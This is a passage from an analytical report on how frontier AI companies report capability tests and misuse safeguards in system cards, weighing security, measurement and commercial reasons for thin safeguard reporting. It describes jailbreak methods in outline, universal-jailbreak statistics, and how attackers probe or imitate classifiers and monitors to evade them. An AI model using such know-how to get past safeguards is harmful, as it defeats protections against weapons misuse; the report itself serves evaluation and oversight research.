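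A further problem is weak elicitation. If testers don't give a model suitable tools or enough attempts, its score will understate what an attacker could get from it. Stein-Perlman's examples, which he says he picked selectively, include large differences:

- Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from an older version of Sonnet. Anthropic said that the two scores were not directly comparable.
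- Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI research test, then about 0.72 after counting several attempts instead of one.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, and on one set the success rate rose from 5 to 100 per cent.

One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that high thresholds may be reasonable, because short tests leave out the long memory and continuous learning that real projects require. A model could beat experts on a test and still be of little use to an attacker. This is a fair reason to be cautious about test scores, but a company that relies on it should say so and explain what results would worry it. The same reader conceded that Anthropic's lack of transparency about its reasoning is a problem.

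These criticisms date from 2025, and the companies have since answered some of them. OpenAI published indicative thresholds for every biology test of Astra. The Future of Life Institute found that GPT-5.5 had up to 12 attempts at professional-level hacking challenges, and praised Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of AI research and scheming. But capability reporting got worse in one respect. Human uplift trials most directly measure how much a model helps a person, and the institute found none for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic had run two for Opus 4.6, the previous version.

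### What this does to the gap

The criticism of capability reporting narrows the gap in one respect and leaves it much as it was in another. Six of the eight questions are about what a company did and found: version, method, trials, baseline, result and outside check. The other two, on the pass mark and on what would change the conclusion, are about how the company got from its results to its decision. With half a point for each partial answer, the companies' scores divide like this:

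| Type of question | Capability findings | Safeguards against misuse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did and found (6 questions) | 86% | 55% | 31 points |
| How the result led to the conclusion (2 questions) | 42% | 29% | 13 points |

Changing one rating by one step would move a figure in the bottom row by about 4 points, so 13 is only a rough estimate. Still, the pattern fits both Reed and colleagues' finding on falsification and Stein-Perlman's complaint. The companies are much better at reporting capability tests than safeguard tests, but only somewhat better at explaining why capability results justify their conclusions than why safeguard results do.

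The first gap might also shrink under a stricter standard. Under STREAM, some of the "fully" ratings for capability tests would drop to "partly", for example where a card lacks a sample question or a full account of elicitation. A comparable standard for safeguards would lower the safeguard ratings too, since none of the companies published the complete set of attacks behind a block rate. STREAM's first version covers neither safeguards nor uplift trials, so applying it wouldn't show how much of the gap would remain.

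Poor capability tests also make the missing evidence on safeguards more important. If weak elicitation leads a company to underestimate what its model can do, the safeguards have to prevent more harm than the company planned for.

### Muse Spark before and after mitigation

In its report on Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026, Meta rated the chemical and biological risk twice, once without mitigations and once with them. None of the five cases uses this format. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta judged that the model without mitigations met its threshold for "high" risk, because the company could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios. With mitigations, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower", which its framework accepts for release.

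This makes explicit that the safeguards have to lower the risk by at least one level, and a critic can ask for evidence that they do. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings describe what a model can do, so safeguards don't change them. OpenAI states separately that the safeguards are sufficient.

Meta's two ratings are still categories, and the second is a claim that the mitigations are sufficient. The ratings alone don't show how often an attacker would get past the mitigations or how far the remaining risk is below the threshold. The first rating may also be too low, since Meta ran its most sensitive tests without external tools and treated the results as a lower bound. By contrast, the comparison of Astra with ordinary and special access measures how the restrictions affect particular cyber tasks, but OpenAI didn't translate the change into a lower level of risk.

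Meta's format is more notable because the company disclosed so little a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute counted one page on severe risks in the card for Llama 4, Meta's previous flagship, and found no quantitative results there. Wan and colleagues gave Meta no points for mitigations. For Muse Spark, the institute counted 19 pages assessing chemical and biological risks and 16 on cyber security.

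## Whether security justifies saying less about safeguards

Security is the most obvious reason to leave details out of a system card, because a precise account of how a safeguard works and where it fails could help attackers get past it. Anthropic gave this as one of its three reasons for redacting the Opus 4 safeguards report, and Google withheld its threat models for Deep Think to prevent misuse. Security can explain the thin reporting on safeguards only if the missing details are ones that would help an attacker.

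### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers read system cards, or learn what is in them.
2. Some details about safeguards make an attack cheaper.
3. The company can't repair the weakness before attackers use it.
4. So the company should withhold those details.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for testing such arguments. The paper is about publishing AI research, but most of its questions also apply to system cards.

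The novice in the companies' biological threat models is unlikely to study a 200-page report. Anthropic assumes that such a person would search the internet for terms like "jailbreak". But somebody has to write the jailbreak first, and people who attack models for fun or profit have good reason to read technical details. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most useful to attackers who can apply the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. For safeguards, that probably means skilled amateurs and sellers of jailbreaks, rather than novices or intelligence services. So the premise about readers holds, mostly because novices can use jailbreaks written by people who do read the reports.

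Whether a detail makes an attack easier depends on what the attacker could find out anyway. Every attempt on a protected model reveals something, because the system either answers or blocks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains that the legal scholar Peter Swire's model of when secrecy helps includes how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy loses its value sooner when attackers learn more from each attempt.

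Companies can slow this learning by banning accounts that trigger many flags, but someone with a copy of the classifier could practise on it unnoticed. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news articles. When its developers removed the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

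The UK AI Security Institute's testers had access to the monitors' reasoning when they succeeded against ChatGPT agent. This also suggests that inside knowledge helps, though they may have been more skilled than the other testers.

Flaws take much longer to repair in some fields than in others. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Any remedy would have been expensive, because owners would have had to replace their lock systems one by one. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with software, where the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it over the internet. A classifier on a company's own service is more like software, since one update protects every user. However, Anthropic's repairs have been slower than it hoped.

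In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI relied partly on fixing public jailbreaks before a novice could get enough help from one. That makes it harder for them to justify secrecy by saying that repairs are slow. If they can fix jailbreaks that quickly, they can also limit the damage from a leaked detail. If they can't, secrecy is more valuable, but the case for releasing the model is weaker.

A company can still make both arguments about different threats without contradicting itself. A cyber attack may be over within a day or two. Theft of the model's weights is the extreme case, because the company can't recall a stolen copy.

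### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured it, as long as the key stayed secret. A key is short, so its users can change it quickly after a leak, while a new cipher takes much longer to design and distribute.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how computer security came to accept this principle. They concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object to using secrecy as the main protection, because it creates false confidence and keeps out people who would have found flaws. The American standards agency NIST, for example, requires entrants in its competitions for new cryptographic methods to publish full descriptions of their designs so that the whole field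 can try to break them.

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning have also adopted the principle. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. They allow the defender a small secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

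A learned classifier meets neither condition. What it blocks depends on a very large number of parameters set in training, and none of them works as a key. If the classifier leaks, the company has to train another one, which may have many of the same weaknesses. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, explains that different models often make similar mistakes, so an attack developed on one is likely to work on another. An attacker can also find some of a hidden model's weaknesses by sending it carefully chosen queries, training an imitation on its answers and studying the imitation.

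Some researchers have tried to give classifiers a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier in which one block is secret and the attacker may know everything else about the design. In *The Taboo Trap* (2018), the key determines how the defence checks a network's internal activity, and the defender can change the key after an attack. The safeguards Anthropic described for Opus 4 include no such key. If someone defeats them, the company retrains the classifier or adds another type of defence.

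A classifier has no key that a company can quickly replace after a leak. This gives the company more reason to hide the classifier, but it also makes it risky to rely on the classifier staying hidden. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore more useful as a guide to testing than as a rule about publication. A company can show testers the design and see whether the safeguards still hold. OpenAI partly did this with Astra when it told four outside organisations which layer had blocked them. Results from informed testers are more convincing than results from uninformed ones. They are also safer to publish, because a real attacker who learned the design would know no more about it than the testers did.

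Openness may improve classifiers less than it improved ciphers. Outsiders can find flaws only if they are free to look for them, and Hall and colleagues note that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage such research. But publication also lets outsiders judge a company's claims, a kind of benefit that Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out of their framework.

The history of "anonymised" data shows why outside checks matter. Organisations published records such as Netflix viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Hall and colleagues recount that some experts had doubts early on, but practice changed only after researchers had identified people.

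### What each kind of disclosure gives an attacker

The following table sorts disclosures roughly from most to least useful to an attacker. "Trigger rules" are the exact conditions under which safeguards act, such as the score at which a classifier blocks an answer or the number of flags that sends an account to human review.

| Disclosure | What an attacker gains | Case for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
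| Method of an unrepaired jailbreak | A working attack | Strong until the company repairs it |
| Training data and trigger rules | The means to build a similar classifier and practise on it, or to stay just below the limits | Strong |
| Threat models | The steps at which the company thinks its model would help most | Strong for those steps, weak for the list of attackers and harms covered |
| Architecture | Knowledge of which layers to expect | Moderate for exact settings, weak for an outline |
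| Number of unresolved findings | A sign that searching may pay off | Moderate for a short time, then weak |
| Aggregate block rates | A rough idea of how often known attacks fail | Weak, unless broken down by topic or technique |
| Hours of red-teaming | A rough idea of the effort needed | Weak |

Publishing a biological classifier's training data would help an attacker imitate the classifier, and the data may also contain dangerous questions and answers. There is a stronger case for publishing the general rules, because legitimate users need to know what the model will refuse. OpenAI published its three categories of biological content but not the monitors' exact instructions.

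The case for secrecy also varies between parts of a threat model. Hall and colleagues want developers to say what a system does not protect against as well as what it does. Carlini and colleagues add that without a threat model, a claim about a defence often can't be proved wrong. In 2025 Anthropic published what its safeguards did and did not cover, including that its classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anyone could have discovered that limit by asking a few questions about chemistry. Anthropic has a much better reason to withhold which steps in making a weapon a novice most needs help with. That information would help an attacker whichever model they used, and updating a classifier could not undo the disclosure.

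An attacker who reads that a safeguard blocked 99.7 per cent of prompts learns that a few got through, but not which ones. A breakdown by technique would reveal more. Published rates might also lead attackers to the company with the weakest safeguards, although attackers can compare products by trying them, and the companies' tests differ too much for their rates to give a reliable ranking.

OpenAI's GPT-5 card and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report have already disclosed unrepaired jailbreaks without apparent alarm. The standard compromise in computer security is for a researcher to tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish it after a delay, so that the maker has time to repair it. An AI company could similarly wait a month or two before publishing the number of jailbreaks that testers found.

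An attacker would learn almost nothing from the pass mark, the number of trials, the margin of error or the false-positive rate of a deployed classifier, which are among the details that the companies most often left out. Some information about what would change a company's conclusion could be sensitive, if it reveals how much suspicious activity the company tolerates before it acts. On the whole, security is a poor reason to omit the figures that readers most need to interpret a block rate. It is a better reason to withhold details of the threat model, although readers need those to judge whether the company tested the right things.

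Hall and colleagues identify another reason for secrecy, unrelated to attackers. People who know how a system is measured may raise its score instead of improving the system. If a company's test prompts were public, anyone could train a classifier on them and get a higher score without making the product safer. This justifies withholding the prompts, but not their number or the score.

### What the companies' own choices suggest

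In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all preparing for novices who might use a model to make a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of their safeguards, but Google published none. If security determined what companies publish, those facing the same threat should withhold roughly the same things. Either Anthropic and OpenAI published something useful to attackers, or Google could safely have published more.

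The first possibility looks less likely because, as of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak made public since the classifiers launched. This is weak evidence, since nobody can know what would have happened without the disclosures.

Security could explain the difference. Describing safeguards is riskier for a company whose safeguards are weaker, and an outsider can't rule out that this is why Google doesn't describe its own. But if that is the reason, Google's silence should worry readers because it is a sign of weaker safeguards.

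Differences in vulnerability also don't easily explain changes in what a single company reports. In 2026, Anthropic reported less than before about its biological classifiers but a lot about its cyber safeguards, and Google began to report safeguard tests when its models had become more dangerous.

Capability findings are hazardous too. An attacker can learn from a high score on virology troubleshooting that a model is worth jailbreaking, and a realistic test question about weapons may contain useful information. Companies usually publish the scores and keep the questions private, as OpenAI did with SecureBio's tests. They could report on safeguards in the same way. Anthropic disclosed more in its 2025 report, which includes one of the chemical-weapons questions from its public challenge and the kinds of detail that earned points.

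Developers have good reason to withhold a known weakness in a safeguard, because attackers could exploit it to misuse the model. A capability score shows only that the model is useful. An overall block rate is more like a capability score, because it describes how well the safeguard performs without showing how to bypass it.

OpenAI also published a technical report on how its safeguards failed in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, so it evidently did not think security required silence about even a serious failure.

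### Full evidence for auditors, a redacted version for the public

A company can keep hazardous details from attackers and still let auditors check them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine non-public evidence and give their full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would receive a summarised or redacted version that still explains the audit's scope, how much assurance it provides, and the auditors' conclusions and reasoning.

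For the invented model Heron, the public version might say that an auditor had read the complete threat model and run 2,000 attacks on the release version. It might add that the classifiers blocked 96 per cent of them, against a pass mark of 95 per cent that the company had set in advance. An attacker would learn little from this, but other readers would learn far more than if the public version said only that the classifiers blocked "the great majority" of attacks.

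*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only prompt the model, and they get minimal information about it. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal signals and get substantial information. At the highest, they can inspect and retrain the model, and the company gives them comprehensive information. The levels are for capability tests, but an auditor checking trigger rules or a threat model would probably need at least the middle one.

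Giving evaluators more access makes a leak more damaging. Evaluators who can work with a company's classifiers may learn how to bypass them, and those who work for several companies may carry secrets from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms. They also want evaluators to see only what their task requires.

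These precautions take staff time, and longer tests may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest assessments they consider take more than 20 working days. They argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the costs, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. But that shows only that companies are willing to give the limited access they give now.

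Tiered disclosure also requires the public to trust the auditor. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Only the highest level would rule out significant deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

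An audit can also miss a failure if its scope is too narrow. Testing only Anthropic's biological classifiers would not have revealed that they were not running on its contractors' conversations. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole organisation, reviewing it again after major changes, and using automated monitoring between reviews.

Auditors could also check the redactions. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a later paper by Swire, treats security and competitive motives as separate calculations. Anthropic's reasons for redacting its 2025 report include both, and readers can't tell which applies to a given omission. A company could label each redaction with its reason, and an auditor who had seen the full text could confirm that the ones labelled "security" concern security. This would be useful whether the company redacts by choice or under a legal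 exemption.

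## Why safeguards are harder to measure than capabilities

Companies may also report little about their safeguards because there is no agreed way to measure them. This explanation is better supported than the appeal to security, because the usual way of scoring a model's abilities works badly for safeguards, which have to withstand an opponent.

### Average scores and weakest points

A capability test gives a model a fixed set of tasks and averages the results, so a few badly written questions barely change the score. Human experts can take the same test. As Reed and colleagues explain, the experts' scores give readers a familiar reference point, and a model that scores lower may be too weak to worry about.

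Developers can also assess a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. If the new model consistently scores lower than one its developer has already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new model is safe too. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, describes this as common practice among the Forum's members, which are companies that build frontier models.

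Safeguards are harder to measure than capabilities because attackers keep trying prompts until one works and then use it again, so a safeguard's weakest point matters more than its average performance. There is also no human score to compare the results with. Results go out of date as attackers learn, which is why Anthropic expects the effectiveness of its own safeguards to "shift dynamically".

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result depends on who picks the attacks. Researchers at FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as a false persona, an encoding, or a half-finished document for the model to complete. They combined these into 1,500 attacks on five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyber attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and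 an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among the random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
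| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's safeguards were the same in both columns, but universal jailbreaks were rare among the random attacks and made up nearly half of the expert's attacks. For Grok and Gemini, the two methods identified largely the same subjects as the least protected. Random testing may therefore be good enough to find the weak areas, even though it badly understates what a skilled attacker can do.

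Finding no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 is a good result, but it doesn't rule them out. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), who invented their own methods, had needed only hours to get Fable 5 to answer single cyber questions despite its launch safeguards. Getting single answers is easier than finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic may have changed the safeguards before FAR.AI tested them in July.

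FAR.AI's tests of two Grok models, about two weeks apart, show how quickly a result can become outdated. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number of universal jailbreaks.

Capability tests share part of this problem. A high score proves that a model can do something, but a low score shows only that the testers didn't get it to do more. Similarly, red-teamers who fail to find a jailbreak haven't shown that none exists. In both cases, someone more skilled may succeed later. A company that releases a model because it scored low on a capability test is therefore relying on the same kind of evidence as a company that relies on its safeguards.

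### What a 99.7 per cent block rate leaves open

An average block rate can hide details, as does the one Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4's classifiers. Anthropic made 10,000 prompts by altering 25 biology questions, and the classifiers failed to block about 30 of them.

Suppose that Anthropic altered every question in the same 400 ways, which would give 10,000 prompts. If one of the 400 alterations got past the classifiers on all 25 questions, it would account for 25 failures, or 0.25 per cent of the prompts. An attacker who knew that alteration would have a universal jailbreak, and the block rate could still be 99.7 per cent. The same 30 failures could also mean something much less serious:

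| How the 30 failures are distributed | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Thirty alterations each work on one question | One answer per technique, and no method that carries over |
| One alteration works on all 25 questions, and there are five other failures | A universal jailbreak |
| Thirty alterations all work on the same question | Many ways to get one answer |

The figure of 400 versions per question assumes an even split, but some questions may have had more versions than others because Anthropic removed the most complex alterations. Its report does not say how the failures were distributed, so the block rate can't show whether a universal jailbreak existed.

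The definition of "universal" also matters. Anthropic calls an attack universal if it works on the majority of questions in a domain. With 25 questions, a majority is 13, so 30 failures are enough for at most two such attacks. FAR.AI requires more than 75 per cent, which is at least 19 questions, so 30 failures are enough for only one.

The number of prompts also makes the test look more precise than it is. If the 10,000 prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.1 percentage points. But they were variations on 25 questions, so the test gives much less information about how the classifiers would handle a new question. Anthropic also drew the answers in this part of its testing from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 is a stronger model and might have answered some disguised questions more fully.

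Anthropic could have resolved most of this uncertainty by also publishing the success rate of the most effective single alteration and the number of questions on which at least one alteration worked. An attacker would not learn which alteration to use from either number.

### Six measures and their weaknesses

Companies and researchers have used or proposed at least six measures of how well safeguards work.

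| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | The share of harmful test items that the safeguards stop | It is an average, while attackers look for the exceptions |
| False-positive rate | The share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block | It changes with the mix of requests |
| Expert hours | The time skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak | It depends on who the testers are and what they are told |
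| Availability | The share of days on which a universal jailbreak is public | It covers only the jailbreaks that the company hears about |
| Time to repair | The time between learning of a jailbreak and fixing it | It leaves out the time before the company knew |
| Remaining uplift | The extra success people gain from the model with its safeguards on | It requires expensive human trials, each of which covers few jailbreaks |

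A block rate also counts every failure equally, although one may yield a textbook paragraph and another a working protocol. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of safety benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail, without regard to severity. It also says that a better score may not mean a proportional drop in harm. For example, halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the damage the model does.

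False-positive rates can differ widely between similar classifiers. In Anthropic's early research, its classifiers increased refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In its later experiment on repairing classifiers, one classifier blocked 17.9 per cent of a set of graduate-level biology questions. The two figures come from different versions, but most of the difference is probably due to the requests, since few ordinary users ask about advanced biology. The second figure is much more relevant to a biologist. A company should also measure false positives and block rates on the same version at the same setting, because a stricter classifier blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

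The number of expert hours is a closer measure of how hard the safeguards are to break, which is what matters. But test conditions can make breaking them easier or harder than in a real attack. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader to pass the sixth question. A real attacker has no such grader, but can buy or copy a jailbreak that took someone else 50 hours to find.

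The length of an exercise also limits what it can find. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers uncovered more complex weaknesses by working with the company over a long period than single evaluations would allow. If a team finds no jailbreak in a week, finding one probably takes that team more than a week, but the result doesn't show how much more.

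FAR.AI expresses the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. It estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by random search over its set of building blocks costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that withstood every attack, it gives only a minimum cost. These figures are easier to compare than hours because every model faced the same attacks. Other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking, according to Timm and colleagues.

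Anthropic's forecast of at most one bad day in every five to ten is based on availability. The forecast is less reassuring if the bad days are consecutive, because a novice may then have enough time to finish. A company should therefore report the longest run of bad days as well as the share of days that are bad.

Time to repair has a similar limitation. If a company fixes a jailbreak the day after learning of it, the repair time is one day, even if a buyer had been using the jailbreak for two months. Availability figures would also omit this jailbreak, because it was sold privately rather than made public.

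Remaining uplift is closest to the harm that safeguards are supposed to prevent, but it is the hardest to measure well. A trial with eight people per group, like Anthropic's, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit only if it is very large, about 1.5 standard deviations. A company needs about 45 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a benefit of 0.6 standard deviations, the size OpenAI was looking for with ChatGPT agent. It would also have to repeat the trial for each new kind of jailbreak.

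An easier substitute is to compare capability scores with and without the safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish both results, because the result without safeguards shows how dangerous the model would be on its own and the result with them shows what they achieve. Its survey of company reports found that they rarely contained both. OpenAI later made this kind of comparison by testing GPT-6 Astra with ordinary and special access. Such a comparison is informative about attackers only if the testers try to get past the safeguards.

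### From test results to an estimate of risk

Even a good measurement of a safeguard doesn't show how much risk remains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that the field has no systematic way to turn safeguard tests into risk estimates that a developer can act on. It works through an example argument that safeguards keep the risk below a specified level for AI assistants offered through an API.

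A calculation for the invented model Heron shows where such an argument gets difficult. Suppose 200 people a year would use Heron to plan a biological attack, and its help would raise each person's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. Without safeguards, Heron would add 0.4 successful attacks a year. If only 5 of the 200 could get past the safeguards for long enough to get that help, Heron would add 0.01 a year.

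Tests of the safeguards can roughly support the fortyfold reduction, but they can't show how many people would try or how much Heron helps each of them. If either number is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the final estimate. Anthropic chose a qualitative standard for Claude Opus 4 for this reason.

This helps explain why the companies' pass marks are so vague. To work out what block rate would keep risk at an acceptable level, a company would need to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model and how much it would help them. It can still set a simpler pass mark without those estimates, for example by requiring new safeguards to withstand a given number of hours of expert attack.

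### Proposed standards for testing and reporting

UK AISI began working on a common method for evaluating safeguards before companies started to rely on them. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan made up of five principles. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the post introducing the paper, the institute argues that clear problem statements and evaluation frameworks help a field make progress. The example safety case builds on this plan, and UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as an answer to a challenge the principles left open.

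The industry's own guidance is more developed for capabilities than for safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to assess capabilities: comparing a model with earlier ones, testing whether it removes a specific obstacle to an attack, and simulating large parts of an attack from start to finish. Its report explicitly excludes methods for assessing how well new safeguards work, although the Forum says future reports will address some omitted topics. The report does note that a simulated attack can help a company judge whether proposed safeguards would be adequate.

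Under version 1.0 of FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber attacks. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet this standard and still be insecure. They argue that a model that fails it lacks protections that other developers have already described publicly and deployed. The standard covers how well safeguards should work, not what a company should publish about them.

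Anthropic added its own advice on 13 November 2026. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the company warned that refusal rates and single prompts can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. It recommended simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This rule scores a conversation by its worst response instead of averaging over all of them.

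Anthropic also wants developers to separate tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular measure has changed its behaviour. For a safeguard, the second kind requires comparing results with the safeguard on and off. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the advice includes checking AI graders against human experts, publishing statistical uncertainty and documenting how each test was set up. Most of the recommendations concern the model's behaviour, but they apply equally to the classifiers around it.

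Safeguards appear to have no reporting standard equivalent to STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to chemical and biological capability tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers safeguards only as conditions of a capability test. Under it, a company should report which safeguards were on, whether testers tried to get past them, how hard they tried and how far refusals affected the score. These details help a reader judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a model that refused to answer. They are not a test of the safeguards, and STREAM's first version excludes red-teaming.

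*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* is closer in purpose, since its guidelines cover both what a company should test and what it should report. But comparing results before and after mitigation is only one of the six measures. A full standard would also have to cover false positives, repairs and jailbreaks found after release.

Much of STREAM would also apply to safeguard tests. It calls for reporting the number of test items, the exact version tested, the uncertainty of the results, and whether anyone checked automatic graders against people or other graders. FAR.AI's report shows why checking the graders matters for safeguards. Its automatic graders wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones, and a third of those in biology. This suggests that FAR.AI's counts of jailbreaks are more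 likely to be too low than too high.

STREAM also sensibly gives companies credit for details they say they are withholding because they are sensitive, provided that a third party has vouched for what is missing. A standard for safeguards would need this rule even more, because attackers could use some of the details.

### Publishing imperfect figures

Companies can publish imperfect measurements of their safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic published its red-teaming results together with their limitations, and OpenAI did the same with the recall of its reasoning monitor. Companies already report the results of capability tests, such as Anthropic's uplift trials, with their limitations.

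Withholding a precise figure doesn't fix a narrow test, and it leaves readers less able to judge the result. A reader who knows that 10,000 prompts came from 25 questions can discount the figure, which isn't possible when a company says only that its safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk. A reasonable objection is that a precise figure may reassure readers more than it should, and that a company that wants a better figure can train its safeguards on the test. Anthropic made a related point in its November advice when it wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

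The difficulty of measuring safeguards is a good reason for not publishing a single estimate of the remaining risk, and a partial reason for the missing pass marks. It doesn't explain why companies leave out the number of test items, the hours that red-teamers spent or the version they attacked, because a company knows these facts once it has run the test.

It is also a weak explanation for Google's silence in 2025, since Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same problem. A year later, FAR.AI used only Google's commercial API to measure how well Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted jailbreaks. Google could have run a similar test with much better access and published the result with any warnings it thought necessary.

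## Commercial incentives and the rules on what must be published

Google could have measured its safeguards in 2025 and published the results, but it may have seen little to gain. A system card describes a product, so its writers may be thinking of customers, competitors and lawyers as well as safety researchers. The main laws on frontier AI also don't explicitly require a company to publish a block rate.

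### Five commercial explanations

Commercial incentives could lead to thin reporting on safeguards in several ways, each of which predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Capability results also advertise the model | Companies repeat the results in launch material and say most about abilities that customers want |
| Safeguard methods are proprietary | Companies hide how their safeguards work but publish how well they work |
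| False-positive figures put customers off | Companies publish block rates without the share of legitimate requests blocked |
| A precise claim can be shown to be false and create liability | Companies avoid pass marks and forecasts, especially where the law punishes false statements |
| Release schedules leave little time | Companies release models with tests unfinished and add the results later |

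Direct evidence shows that companies use capability scores to promote models, cite intellectual property as a reason for redaction, and release models before testing is complete. The explanations based on false positives and liability are inferences from what the companies leave out.

OpenAI used a dangerous-capability test as advertising when it listed GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score in its launch post and put the caveat only in the system card. Dangerous cyber skills are also useful to defenders, whereas the ability to plan a biological attack attracts few customers. If advertising caused the gap between capability and safeguard reporting, the gap should be wider for cyber security than for biology. Google's 2025 documents fit this prediction, but the 2026 cyber cases from Anthropic and OpenAI have the smallest gaps in the comparison. Advertising explains which scores appear in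 a launch post better than it explains what is missing from the safeguards chapter.

Anthropic's official grounds for redaction include protecting "trade secrets, or other confidential business information", and OpenAI may redact or summarise its results to protect intellectual property. A competitor could learn something from a detailed classifier design but hardly anything from a block rate, so a company worried about imitation should withhold the design rather than the rate. Anthropic and OpenAI often did nearly the opposite, describing their layers of protection at length but omitting test-set sizes and pass marks. Trade secrets may still explain some omissions, such as the classifiers' training data.

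The explanation based on false positives fits the published figures better. Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for the classifiers it deployed with Claude Opus 4 and Fable 5, and OpenAI gave none for GPT-5's monitors. A laboratory choosing between two models would want to know how often each would refuse to help with its work, and a company with a high false-positive rate has a reason not to publish it.

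No company has given this as its reason, though, and Astra's card is an exception. In it, OpenAI reported how many harmless biology requests the model allowed with its safeguards on, and how little exploit-writing work Astra completed for users with ordinary access. The second figure is unflattering, but OpenAI published it beside the much higher figure for vetted users, and the comparison also showed defenders why they should apply for special access.

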